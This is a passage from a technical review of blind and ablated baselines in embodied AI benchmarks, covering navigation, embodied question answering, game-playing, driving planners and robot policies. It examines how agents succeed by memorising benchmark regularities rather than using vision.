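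In unfamiliar buildings, student forcing put the full agent ahead of the agent retrained without vision, mainly by making the blind agent worse. The full agent gained 2.2 points, while the blind agent lost 8.2 and fell below the hand-written rule. A blind agent can't see that it has left the route, so the corrections it receives in training probably look close to random.

If the question is whether Room-to-Room requires sight, each agent should have the training that suits it best. The best full agent reached 21.8% and the best agent without vision 22.1%, so the gap for vision almost disappears. (The student-forcing scores are also slightly flattering, because each is the highest that the agent reached on these test routes at any point in training.)

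### Why action history carries information

When trained with teacher forcing, the agent that knew only its past actions and available moves scored 17.1% in unfamiliar buildings, slightly more than the hand-written rule. It could detect from the available moves when the way ahead was closed. The rest of its score came from the order and number of actions in a typical route.

Choosing actions only by how often they occur ignores which actions came before and how long the agent has been moving. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) moved the Room-to-Room routes into a simulator with much smaller steps, where 68% of the demonstrated actions are "forward", 15% "left", 15% "right" and 2% "stop". An agent that draws each action at random from these frequencies will follow a left turn with a right turn 15% of the time, which undoes it. It also has an 18% chance of stopping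 within its first ten actions (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and a 13% chance of still going after a hundred (0.98¹⁰⁰), although the demonstrated routes average about 56 actions. An agent that remembers its past actions can avoid both problems.

In THOR-Nav, a task built by Thomason and colleagues, an agent in a simulated kitchen must approach a fridge, a garbage can or a microwave. The full agent succeeded in 77.7% of attempts in familiar kitchens and 18.1% in unfamiliar ones. Without vision, it succeeded in 4.0% and 3.5%, about the same as with action history alone, so vision mattered a great deal here even with teacher forcing. Without the instruction, it succeeded in 35.6% of attempts in familiar kitchens, close to the one in three expected of an agent that could find all three objects but had to guess which one to approach.

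In the navigation part of embodied question answering, removing the question barely changed how close agents got to the object. Agents that started 30 actions from the object ended an average of 4.17 metres away with all their inputs, 4.11 metres without the question and 4.64 metres without images. The full agent apparently did not use the question to decide where to go.

### Stronger agents, same problem

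A weak agent might simply be bad at using its camera. For *Are You Looking?* (2019), a team retrained two of the strongest Room-to-Room agents of the time, Speaker-Follower and Self-Monitoring, with their visual features set to zero. The team left out the extra training data and search procedures that the published systems had used. The success rates in percent were:

| Agent and training | Familiar, no vision | Familiar, with vision | Unfamiliar, no vision | Unfamiliar, with vision |
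|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower, teacher forcing | 34.1 | 40.4 | 35.2 | 29.0 |
| Speaker-Follower, student forcing | 29.7 | 53.3 | 31.7 | 29.0 |
| Self-Monitoring, teacher forcing | 34.3 | 44.0 | 32.2 | 32.8 |
| Self-Monitoring, student forcing | 36.1 | 62.8 | 39.7 | 40.5 |

Vision added between 6 and 27 points in buildings the agents had trained in. In new buildings, it added less than a point to Self-Monitoring's score and made Speaker-Follower worse. Student forcing greatly improved the sighted agents in the training buildings, but the benefit of vision still didn't carry over to new ones.

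The likely cause is overfitting. The training set contained only 61 buildings, so an agent could learn to associate the word "staircase" with the look of particular staircases. The team tried replacing or supplementing the usual image features with the output of an object detector, which gives labels such as "white door". Using both kinds of feature, Speaker-Follower scored 39.8% in unfamiliar buildings, 4.6 points above its best version without vision. The photographs therefore did contain useful information, and the earlier negative gap came from how the agent processed them.

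Sighted and blind agents with similar average scores also often succeeded on different routes. Averaging the action scores of a sighted and a blind Self-Monitoring agent at every step gave 46.9% in unfamiliar buildings, compared with 43.5% for two sighted agents and 41.0% for two blind ones. A combination of three agents trained together, two using different kinds of image feature and one using no visual input, reached 51.9%. A single agent with both kinds of image feature scored 39.5%, although it had access to the same information.

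The design of Room-to-Room helps explain why the blind agents did so well. An agent can only jump to a neighbouring viewpoint, and there are often only a few. If the instruction is to turn left at the couch and only one left turn is available, the agent doesn't need to see the couch. Blind agents in this benchmark still know which directions are open, and they never collide with furniture.

### Answering questions without looking

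The lookup table in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* did well on the dataset introduced in *Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2018). *Blindfold Baselines* also reports a slightly better baseline, which averages the word vectors in each question (lists of numbers that encode each word's meaning) and feeds the result to a linear classifier. It scored 50.3%, beating every published agent that started 30 or 50 steps from the object and all but one that started 10 steps away.

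Poor navigation might explain why those agents didn't do better. Thomason and colleagues removed that problem by giving the answering model the last five images from the correct route. The full model then scored 64.0%, the question-only model 48.8%, the image-only model 44.2% and the majority answer 19.8%. Adding images of the right place to the question thus raised the score by about 15 points. *Blindfold Baselines* found a gain of only about 6 points in a similar test, from 50.3% to 56.5%, but the two tests used different models, and Thomason and colleagues used an expanded version of the data.

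The creators of the dataset had tried to prevent this. They measured how evenly the answers to each question were spread, using normalised entropy, which is 0 if a question always has the same answer and 1 if all its answers are equally common. They dropped every question below 0.5. But that threshold allows very lopsided questions. Take an invented question with four possible answers, one of which is right in 80% of houses while the others share the remaining 20% equally. Its normalised entropy is

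−[0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 3 × 0.0667 log₂ 0.0667] / log₂ 4 ≈ 0.52

A blind model still receives the question, and one that has learned the usual answer is right four times in five. In the real data, half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?" are grey.

The blindfold classifier scored 53.3% on questions about colours and 51.7% on questions about locations, but only 9.1% on questions about what is on, above, below or next to something. The training data was less useful for this last type, which made up 2.4% of the training questions and had a much wider spread of answers.

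IQUAD V1, another dataset of questions about simulated rooms, was better protected against guessing. Its questions ask whether an object is present, how many there are (from none to three), or whether one object is inside another. Objects are placed at random so that no answer is more common than the others. Guessing is right half the time on the yes-or-no questions and a quarter of the time on the counting questions, an average of 41.7% over the three types. Thomason and colleagues found that a question-only model scored exactly that. A model that saw a complete map of the objects but no question scored 43.5%, so neither the question nor knowledge of the room was much use alone. The full model scored 88.3%.

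### When blind agents fail

Later benchmarks reported these controls from the start. In *ALFRED*, Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) gave agents household tasks such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker. In familiar rooms, their basic agent completed 2.1% of tasks, compared with 0.2% without language and none without vision. They concluded that both inputs were necessary.

The evidence from unfamiliar rooms is much weaker. The full agent completed 0.5% of the 1,529 test instructions, or about eight, and each blind baseline completed 0.2%, or about three. People completed 91% of a sample of the same tasks.

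Shridhar and colleagues also ran a test that avoids scores so close to zero. They moved the agent through the demonstration up to a chosen step, such as picking up a knife, and then let it attempt that step on its own. In unfamiliar rooms, the basic agent averaged 45% on these steps (adjusted for path length), and the agent without language averaged 30%. Language made no useful difference to heating things in familiar rooms (85% with it, 87% without), presumably because an agent standing at a microwave has little else to do. The agent without vision scored below 2% on every kind of step. To pick something up in ALFRED, an agent must mark the object's pixels in the camera image, and without the image it can only memorise where such objects usually appear.

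All the ALFRED agents were trained with teacher forcing. Student forcing is easy to set up when an agent only moves around, because a program can recalculate the shortest path from wherever the agent ends up. But a household agent can make mistakes it cannot undo. If the task is to put a whole apple in the fridge and the agent slices the only apple, there is no correct next action to teach.

Krantz and colleagues took away the network of viewpoints. In their version of Room-to-Room, called VLN-CE, the agent moves forward 0.25 metres or turns 15 degrees at a time and can get stuck on obstacles. A rule that picked a random heading and walked forward now reached the goal in 3% of attempts in unfamiliar buildings, whereas a similar rule had reached 16.3% in the original. The retrained blind agents did much worse too, but not all of them:

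| Inputs | Success in unfamiliar buildings |
|---|---|
| Colour images, depth and instructions | 20% |
| No colour images | 17% |
| No depth | 4% |
| Neither colour images nor depth | 0% |
| No instructions | 17% |
| Random actions | 3% |

Removing all vision reduced the agent's success rate to zero, the opposite of the earlier finding from Room-to-Room. Removing the instructions lowered it by only 3 points, to 17%, even though the task is to follow instructions. Krantz and colleagues attribute the 17% to regularities in the routes, which the agent could exploit once it was able to get around. The full agent was therefore mostly moving sensibly through buildings and making little use of the instructions.

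They suggest that depth matters so much because it lets an agent learn early on to move without collisions, and that following instructions is very hard to learn until it can do this. The result is consistent with this explanation, but removing depth also removed the agent's earlier practice at navigation. The network that processed depth images had already been trained to navigate to a given point, while the one for colour images had been trained to classify photographs. A fairer test would have given both networks the same kind of earlier training.

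These results also come from plain imitation of demonstrated routes. Krantz and colleagues then trained the full agent with DAgger, which mixes the demonstrator's actions with the agent's own and gradually shifts towards the agent's. Success in unfamiliar buildings rose from 20% to 26%. They didn't report blind baselines for that version, so it isn't clear whether better training would have widened the small gap between agents with and without instructions, as student forcing did in Room-to-Room.

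### Language-model agents without images

All of these agents were fairly small networks trained on a single task. Researchers have since started using general-purpose models that take text and images and need no training on the task. Testing these models without images usually means leaving the images out of the prompt, so the result is a disabled gap. This gap may be less misleading than for the older agents, because the training of general-purpose models includes many prompts that contain only text.

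Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EmbodiedBench*, ran this comparison with two OpenAI models from 2024 on four sets of simulated tasks. The scores are success rates in percent:

| Tasks | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, no images | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, no images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (EB-ALFRED) | 56.3 | 58.0 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
| Household tasks (EB-Habitat) | 59.0 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 36.7 |
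| Navigation | 57.7 | 17.4 | 32.8 | 8.3 |
| Robot arm | 28.9 | 16.2 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

EB-ALFRED uses the same kind of household tasks as ALFRED, where the agent without vision had completed practically nothing. In ALFRED, an agent had to steer around the room and mark objects in the image. In EB-ALFRED, it picks from a list of commands such as "find an apple", and the simulator finds the apple. It also receives text explaining why an action failed. Removing that feedback lowered GPT-4o's success by 10 points on the basic tasks, a larger effect than removing the images had on the whole set. In *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2*, household agents almost never succeeded with blacked-out cameras, so EB-ALFRED's result without images doesn't hold for every household benchmark.

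GPT-4o did no worse without images even on the tasks that Yang and colleagues wrote to test visual perception, which identify objects by colour or shape. In EB-ALFRED, it completed 46% of these with images and 52% without, though with only 50 tasks the difference could easily be chance. Images did help on the longest tasks in EB-Habitat, where GPT-4o completed 64% with them and 36% without, a difference that doesn't show in the average for the whole set.

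GPT-4o clearly depended on images for navigation. Without them its score fell by 40 points, and on the longest routes it fell from 55% to zero. The actions in these tasks are small movements, and the text feedback covers little more than whether a move was valid. The robot arm results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o lost nearly 13 points, but GPT-4o-mini scored so close to zero with images that its score could barely fall. The standard prompt for the robot arm tasks also includes estimated object positions, so a model that still received them without the images would not have been fully blind.

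### Newer question-answering benchmarks

The simulated-house test by Garg and colleagues, where an agent that never reached its target matched a blind one, also included a control that received only the answer options. This control scored 39.0%, compared with 33.0% for guessing. On questions about which object appeared first, it scored 60.3%, and adding the question and the target room's name lowered accuracy to 43.8%. On questions about which room something was in, the same addition raised accuracy from 28.7% to 65.0%. The room name may give away many of those answers, but Garg and colleagues point out that only a version without it could confirm this.

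The breakdown also explains an odd result on questions about objects that dropped out of view. The agent with images did far better than the blind one on these questions, but the oracle, which received images from the correct route, scored only 39.6%, well below the 61.8% of the agent with images. The oracle's images showed the first and last moments when the object was visible but left out the later ones that would have shown it gone, so the oracle isn't a usable upper reference point for these questions.

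OpenEQA, a widely used successor to the original task, asks for free-form answers instead of a choice among options. According to *Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering* (2025), it has 1,636 questions about more than 180 indoor environments, and a language model grades each answer on a scale that the researchers convert to 0–100. In the version where an agent must explore for itself, a blind baseline can end up inside the full agent's score. *HIMM* (2026) reports results under a rule that whenever the agent fails to answer, GPT-4o answers for it without any images. If f is the share of questions that the agent leaves unanswered, the reported score is

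(1 − f) × (average on the agent's own answers) + f × (average on the blind answers)

Suppose an agent answers 80% of the questions with an average score of 60, and blind answers with an average score of 35 fill in for the other 20%. The reported score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 35 = 55, and an agent that answered no questions would still get 35. These filled-in answers add nothing to the companion score in *HIMM*, which also accounts for path length.

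A blind baseline that scores at chance is more reassuring, but how reassuring depends on what the baseline could have learned. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) tests memory of long first-person recordings. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, scored 23.8% on 1,017 of its questions, where guessing among four options would score 25%. That suggests the wording of the questions and options reveals little about the answers. However, Qwen3-8B hadn't trained on the benchmark's questions, so it couldn't have learned patterns in them the way the blindfold baselines of 2018 learned the usual colour of a bathtub from their own benchmark's questions.

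### The best navigators now

By 2026, general-purpose models could navigate far better than any of the agents above. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen of them on 100 routes from Krantz and colleagues' benchmark. Each model could ask for a colour image from the front camera, move forward, turn or stop. It had no depth sensor, map, position reading or collision signal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the goal in 83.0% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 82.3%, compared with 94% for a human tester using the same controls.

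Depth isn't necessary for the task, though it may well have been for a small network that had to learn movement and language from one dataset. In 2020, an agent with colour images but no depth reached 4%. Extra spatial information still helps. Adding tools that build a map from depth, and a program that suggests places to go, raised the best result to 88%.

The suggested places alone helped small models a lot. Qwen3.5-4B rose from 5% to 43% when it chose among them instead of making small movements, while the strongest models barely changed. The network of viewpoints in the original Room-to-Room gave agents a similar advantage. The suggestions also complicate any future blind baseline. The program picks those places using panoramic images, so a model that received the suggestions but no pictures would still benefit from sight.

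Zhou and colleagues don't report a run without images or one without instructions. A blind model would probably do very badly, since it would have to work out its whole route from the written directions and couldn't see walls. The blind run would still be worth doing because Zhou and colleagues can't rule out that some of the models had trained on these benchmarks, and a model that had memorised routes might reach a surprising number of goals without images. The result without instructions is harder to predict, given that in 2020 an agent without them came within 3 points of the full one.

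## How can an agent succeed without the sense it seems to need?

Blind agents matched sighted ones in Room-to-Room, but they never reached the goal in VLN-CE, where they had to get around the furniture themselves. When a blind agent succeeds, it has probably either learned a substitute skill, such as finding its way by touch, or memorised an answer that works because the test's tasks are so similar.

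The delivery robot with tape over its lens might reach reception by following the wall, in which case it would probably cope in another building too. Or it might replay a fixed list of movements (40 metres forward, turn left, 12 metres forward), which would fail as soon as someone moved the reception desk. On the usual route, both robots deliver the parcel and show the same small gap between sighted and blind scores. To tell them apart, researchers have to change whatever the memorised answer depends on and measure whether the score drops.

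### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, by Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, is the most detailed study of a substitute skill. It used the Habitat task of reaching a point from its coordinates. The agents had no camera, depth sensor or touch sensor. At each step, an agent received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to its starting point, worked out from its movements. It could take up to 2,000 actions per episode. The test had 1,008 episodes in 18 buildings the agents had never trained in, and in every episode the shortest path was at least 10% longer than a straight line.

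The blind agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, with an SPL (success weighted by path length) of 62.9. An agent with a depth camera succeeded in 94.0%, with an SPL of 83.0. Sight therefore made little difference to the success rate, but the sighted agent took much shorter routes.

The sighted agent's figures, however, come from a different paper, and that agent trained on a larger collection of buildings. The 20-point gap in SPL therefore combines the effects of the camera and the extra training data. If the extra buildings helped, the gap would be smaller between agents trained on the same buildings. The one-point difference in success is within the margin of error.

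The blind agent that Savva and colleagues trained in 2019 succeeded in only 62% of attempts in one set of buildings. It had a limit of 500 actions and a different training method, so it's hard to say what accounts for the improvement. But 62% was far below what a blind agent could achieve.

To judge how good an SPL of 62.9 is, Wijmans and colleagues compared the trained agents with the Bug algorithm, a classic hand-written method. The Bug heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits until it gets around it. Its main difficulty is choosing whether to go left or right, so they gave one version an oracle that always made the better choice. This version reached the goal every time, but its SPL was only 46.0, so the trained agents were doing something more efficient than following walls in the better direction.

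### What replaces sight

The trained agents followed walls and spent most of each episode close to one, even though their reward favoured reaching the goal quickly. A blind agent can locate obstacles only by bumping into them, and in an unfamiliar building a wall is a reasonable guide to where the free space is.

The agents had no collision sensor, but they could detect a collision because a forward action then moved them less than usual. Wijmans and colleagues tested whether the agent's memory, a list of 3,072 numbers that the network updates at every step, contained this information. Given only these numbers, a simple classifier detected whether the last action had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Using just ten of the numbers still gave 96% accuracy.

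Memory was essential. When the researchers limited it to the current observation, success fell to nearly zero. As they lengthened it, performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel on average. These agents had trained with unlimited memory and may have coped badly with losing it. Agents trained from the start with a fixed memory length did better at the same length, but even with 256 steps, the longest memory the researchers could train, they did not match the original agents with their full memory.

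A further experiment tested what the memory contained. One blind agent travelled from a start point to a goal. The researchers then copied its final memory into a second blind agent, which they had trained to use such memories, and gave it the same start and goal. The second agent's SPL was 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first. It took more direct paths and cut out loops in which the first agent had explored a dead end and come back. Of 216 sampled episodes, 62% contained at least one such loop, and the loops averaged about 8 metres.

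The copied memory contributed less than the full 22-point increase. A second agent that started with an empty memory scored about 72, possibly in part because the comparison left out the 5% of episodes in which the first agent never arrived. Copying the memory of an untrained network guided along the same path did no better than an empty memory. Over these two controls, the trained agent's memory added 13 points of SPL and 4 points of success.

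The copied memory was equally useful for the return journey, from the goal back to the start. This makes it unlikely that the memory was just a recording of the actions taken. Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory, limited to areas within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by its overlap with the true one:

overlap = area in both plans / area in either plan

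The average was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% using the memory of an untrained network. These are rough maps, and some of their accuracy comes from what the drawing network had learned about houses in general. When an agent had walked beside one wall, for example, the drawing network often added a parallel wall to make a corridor.

When the team repeated this analysis with a depth-camera agent, the results were mixed. Maps from the trained agent's memory were slightly worse than those from an untrained network's on the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%) but better on another (61.8% against 53.1%). The researchers suspect that an agent develops a map only when the problem has no easier solution, and a camera may provide one. If they are right, the blind agent lacks a camera but has a skill that the sighted agent may never have needed. A near-zero gap in success would then mean that mapping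 and sight work about equally well for reaching the goal, but it wouldn't show how much the sighted agent relies on its camera.

The agents achieved their success rate in simulation, where they always knew exactly how far they had moved. A real robot's wheels slip, and small errors in its estimated position add up over 89 metres. Wijmans and colleagues did not test their agents with noisy movements.

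### The same network, memorising one house

A control in the study produced the other kind of success. The researchers kept the same network, senses and training procedure, but trained each agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, so a given pair of numbers always marked the same spot. In the main experiment, the origin was wherever the agent started, so the same pair could mark a bathroom in one episode and a staircase in the next.

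With fixed coordinates, an agent could learn which way to turn at each spot in the house. In the house it had trained in, it succeeded in 100% of episodes and took nearly perfect routes, with an SPL of 99, instead of following walls. It succeeded in 0% of episodes elsewhere.

If this agent were tested only in the house it had learned, it would look like the best navigator in the study. Its score would seem to show that sight is unnecessary, even though the agent had learned only the layout of one building. Testing it in a new house distinguishes it from the agents that succeeded 95.1% of the time in buildings they had never visited.

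### Winning battles from the clock

Games often repeat more exactly than buildings do. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of 14 battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit and the team fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that saw nothing of the battle and received only their own identity number and the number of steps since the start. Such a policy is called open-loop because it can't react to what happens.

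A policy like this can work perfectly if nothing in the game is random. Suppose that every battle starts in the same state s₀, and that the state and the team's actions completely determine the next state:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

Now take a sighted team that always chooses its actions by a fixed rule, a(t) = π(s(t)). It will go through the same states in the same order in every battle, so its actions at step 37 will always be the same. A list of actions by step number reproduces its play exactly. The retrained gap for sight can then be zero even if the sighted team uses what it sees at every step. (The navigation agents that got by on their action history relied on much looser regularities.)

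Ellis and colleagues used two training algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. With MAPPO, the blind agents did as well as sighted ones on several maps. On others they did clearly worse but still won often. On a few maps, including 2c_vs_64zg, they learned nothing, but blind agents trained with QMIX did well on 2c_vs_64zg. If the researchers had tried only MAPPO, they might have concluded that this map requires sight. Blind agents failed with both algorithms on only four maps.

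These agents were blind only when they acted. The training algorithm used the full state of the battle to help evaluate their actions, as is usual in this benchmark.

The team also looked for the same regularity in sighted agents. QMIX estimates a value for each situation, which is the expected reward from then on. The researchers trained a new network to predict these values from the step number alone, with every feature of the battle blanked out. For most of the battle, its typical error was 5–10% of the average value, so the step number was almost enough to predict QMIX's estimates.

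Ellis and colleagues' new version of the benchmark, SMACv2, gives each side a random mix of units and random starting positions. Open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on any of its maps, including those where sighted agents often won. Ellis and colleagues conclude that they have fixed the problem. They are probably right, although the open-loop agents in this test used only MAPPO, the algorithm that had already missed a blind solution on the old maps. QMIX's value predictions also support the conclusion, because blanking out the features increased their error by at least 12% of the average value on the new maps they tested, compared with at most 7% on the old ones.

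### The Brute and sticky actions

Atari games are another standard test for learned agents, and the original console had no source of randomness. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, describe an algorithm called the Brute that takes advantage of this. It works as follows:

1. Record every game played so far as a tree, with a branch wherever two games diverged.
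2. Replay the branch that led to the highest score.
3. Occasionally try a random action instead.
4. If the score improves, follow the new branch from then on.

The Brute stores what appears on the screen only to keep track of which branch it is on. It never learns that similar screens call for similar actions, so it treats a situation that differs slightly from its records as completely new. Despite this, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games in an earlier comparison.

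To stop agents from winning this way, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At every step, there is a 25% chance that the game ignores the agent's new choice and repeats the previous action. They trained the Brute and DQN, a well-known neural-network agent that learns from the screen, with and without this change. The average scores were:

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
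|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN until the researchers added sticky actions. Its score then fell by about 96% in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN's barely changed.

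The collapse occurs because a memorised sequence is unlikely to play out exactly on time. If it switches from one action to another 20 times, and each switch has a 75% chance of happening on time, the chance that they all do is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. One late switch is enough to put the game in a state that the Brute may never have recorded. An agent that responds to the screen can see that its character has moved slightly too far and correct for it.

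Replacing some actions with random ones would also defeat memorisation, but it can ruin good play. In Q\*bert, one wrong jump sends the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, a careful agent can stop pressing the joystick before reaching the edge, so the game's difficulty changes less.

Random starts worked in StarCraft but are a weaker defence in Atari. A common method is to begin each game with a random number of idle steps. Everything after those steps is still predictable, so the Brute can memorise a separate sequence of actions for each starting point and use the screen to tell which one it is at. The open-loop agents in StarCraft couldn't see their starting positions, and random teams and positions produced far too many combinations to memorise.

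### Planning a car's path without cameras

The best-known case outside games comes from driving. nuScenes is a dataset of about 1,000 short drives, mostly in Boston and Singapore, recorded by cars with cameras and laser scanners. Researchers often use it to test planners, which predict where the car should go over the next three seconds. The main score is the average distance, in metres, between the predicted path and the one the human driver took. A second score, the collision rate, is the share of predicted paths that run into another road user.

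Researchers call this open-loop evaluation because the car never follows the predicted path. The planners respond to their inputs, so unlike the StarCraft agents, they aren't open-loop policies.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network, AD-MLP, without any images or laser data. They added its inputs one at a time:

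| Inputs | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recent path | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| Recent path and acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| Recent path, acceleration and speed | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
| All of these and a navigation command | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD-Base, a planner with cameras | 0.37 m | 0.14% |

AD-MLP's error was about 20% lower than that of the best camera-based planner in the comparison. The camera-based planner had fewer collisions, but by only two or three cases out of 4,819. The collision measure was also too coarse for such a small difference. It divided the road into half-metre squares and counted about 2% of the human drivers' paths as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything.

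Zhai and colleagues call AD-MLP an impractical toy that could not drive a real car. It also received information that a blind baseline should not have, because its navigation command was calculated from the path it had to predict. The command was "turn left" or "turn right" if the car moved more than 2 metres to that side within the next three seconds, and "go straight" otherwise.

The recent path raises a similar concern, because a human had driven it. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the path but kept the command. Their version, Ego-MLP, had an average error of 0.35 metres and a collision rate of 0.37%, measured on a finer grid. VAD, using both cameras and speed, scored 0.37 metres and 0.33%. When they trained VAD without any information about the car's own motion, its error rose to 1.25 metres.

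The obvious reason the blind planners succeed is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving. Continuing straight at the current speed gives an average error of 0.83 metres, which is lower than VAD's error with cameras alone.

Li and colleagues then counted how often the predicted paths crossed the edge of the road, a measure on which sight should matter. The go-straight rule's paths crossed it in 8.62% of cases, Ego-MLP's in 2.93%, VAD's in 2.47%, and those of UniAD, another planner with cameras, in 1.59%. Cameras did help these planners stay on the road, a benefit that was not visible in the error in metres.

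Finally, they tested VAD with blank images. Its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, even though it could no longer detect a single object. Halving its speed reading raised the error to 3.19 metres. Some increase is inevitable, since a planner given half the true speed should predict a shorter path, but VAD apparently made little use of its images to correct the false reading.

### Why speed says so much about the next three seconds

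Cars are heavy, and three seconds isn't long. A car with speed v and steady acceleration a covers a distance of

d = vt + ½at²

in t seconds. At a constant 10 metres per second, it will be 10, 20 and 30 metres further on after one, two and three seconds. If the driver speeds up by an unexpected 0.5 metres per second squared, the prediction will be wrong by 0.25, 1 and 2.25 metres. The error grows with the square of the time, so a planner can do well over three seconds with a method that would be hopeless over thirty. Acceleration and turning rate improve the prediction further, which is why Ego-MLP did so much better than the rule of going straight.

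Speed and acceleration also contain information about the scene, because the human driver was looking at it. Suppose a traffic light turns red and the driver starts to brake. A planner without cameras can't see the light, but its inputs show that the car is slowing down, and the best guess is that it will continue to slow down. This doesn't replace sight, because it depends on the driver having already seen the scene and started the right manoeuvre. If the planner were driving, the car's speed would reflect only the planner's own earlier decisions.

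The way a planner learns affects whether it can make good use of the car's measured speed. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports scores on another driving benchmark, nuPlan, for planners trained with and without information about the car's own motion. Adding this information lowered the score of a planner that learned by imitating human drivers from 61.25 to 54.76. It raised the score of one that learned by reinforcement, from the results of its own simulated driving, from 78.79 to 90.38. According to the paper, imitation encourages a planner to copy coincidental links between the car's motion and the driver's next move, whereas reinforcement learning teaches it how the car's motion limits what it can do.

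### Do newer driving tests require cameras?

*NAVSIM* (2024) tried to remove the easy cases. It scores a four-second path in simulation, out of 100, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving comfortably. On unfiltered data, a rule that kept the same speed and direction scored 79, compared with 91 for the human driver. *NAVSIM* removed every scene in which the rule scored above 80 or the human driver scored below 80. The rule's score fell to 22 and the human's rose to 95.

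Small networks without cameras do much worse on this benchmark than on nuScenes. But Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, found that the benchmark still doesn't require a planner to see the traffic. They took DrivoR, a strong camera-based planner, and replaced its images with memories, which were stored features from earlier drives through the same place. The planner could retrieve up to ten memories recorded within 20 metres of its location. These contained the layout of the road and perhaps how busy it usually was, but nothing about the cars, pedestrians or traffic lights at that moment. They then trained the planner a little further to use the memories.

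They compared the results on two versions of NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, in which a planner has to drive 220 simulated routes itself:

| Planner | NAVSIM v1 score | NAVSIM v2 score | Bench2Drive routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network without cameras | 66.4 | 14.2 | 0.0% |
| DrivoR without cameras | 72.9 | 28.3 | 2.4% |
| DrivoR with memories instead of cameras | 91.1 | 45.0 | 9.5% |
| DrivoR with cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 30.5% |

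The small network on Bench2Drive is AD-MLP, which had beaten the camera-based planners on nuScenes but completed no routes here. To test DrivoR without cameras, Löwens and colleagues skipped the parts of the network that read image features. Their main description of this control doesn't mention retraining, so part of its low score might come from disrupting the trained network.

On NAVSIM v1, the planner with memories scored within 2.6 points of the one with cameras. The best camera-based planners have little room to increase that lead, because *DriveZero* (2026) reports a score of 94.8, the same as the human driver's. Löwens and colleagues found that their planner avoided most collisions by driving cautiously, particularly where traffic was likely, which reduced its progress. In most of the stops they examined for red lights or crosswalks, the car was already braking when the test began.

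Second-hand sight of this kind isn't available in Bench2Drive, where the car starts each route standing still. The routes are also much longer than four seconds, and the ones that the planner with memories completed took 79 seconds on average. It did finish all five routes of one type, in which another car merges onto a highway, by always slowing down before the merge. This memorised regularity worked because there was very little other traffic.

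DrivoR might have done well with cameras because it recognised streets from its training data, which overlaps heavily with the test data. Löwens and colleagues checked this with a driving version of the one-house test. They removed all Pittsburgh scenes from the training data, retrained the planner with cameras, and tested it only in Pittsburgh. It scored 42.7, slightly higher than the 39.0 it got when Pittsburgh was included. A similar test on Bench2Drive also showed no loss. So the planner could work out the layout of an unfamiliar road from its images. But on NAVSIM, a planner needs little more than that layout and the car's initial motion.

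Making the planner drive does not always change this. On HUGSIM, a simulator with drives of up to 56 seconds, the planner scored 36.4 with cameras, 32.2 with memories and 29.1 with neither. The scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight, so the cameras add little useful information.

RealEngine, another simulator, allows a clearer comparison because it can run the same scenes in several ways. When DrivoR only had to predict a path, it scored 86.6 with cameras and 87.1 with memories. When it had to drive, it scored 88.2 and 72.3. When the researchers added extra cars that it had to react to, it scored 53.8 and 28.1. This last comparison uses only 21 tests, but it is the one in which the planner most needs to see what is ahead.

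Some planners described as working without perception still use visual input. *GGDriver* (2026) uses "perception-free planning" to mean that its planner learns without perception labels, which are human annotations of the objects and lanes in a scene. Its score of 94.2 on NAVSIM v1 therefore doesn't show how well an agent can drive blind.

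## Do robot policies use the instructions and camera images they are given?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Many also take the robot's joint positions as input. Researchers make most VLA models by fine-tuning a vision-language model on recordings of people operating robots.

The most common test for these models is LIBERO, in which a simulated arm moves bowls, bottles and other household objects. Strong models complete more than 95% of its tasks, but on three of its four task groups, a policy that has never received an instruction can do nearly as well.

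### What the scene gives away

Each group of tasks, called a suite, contains ten. As Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the suites differ in how much the instruction adds to what the policy can see:

- In Goal, one scene serves all ten tasks. The arm might have to put a bowl in a drawer or on the stove, and only the instruction specifies which.
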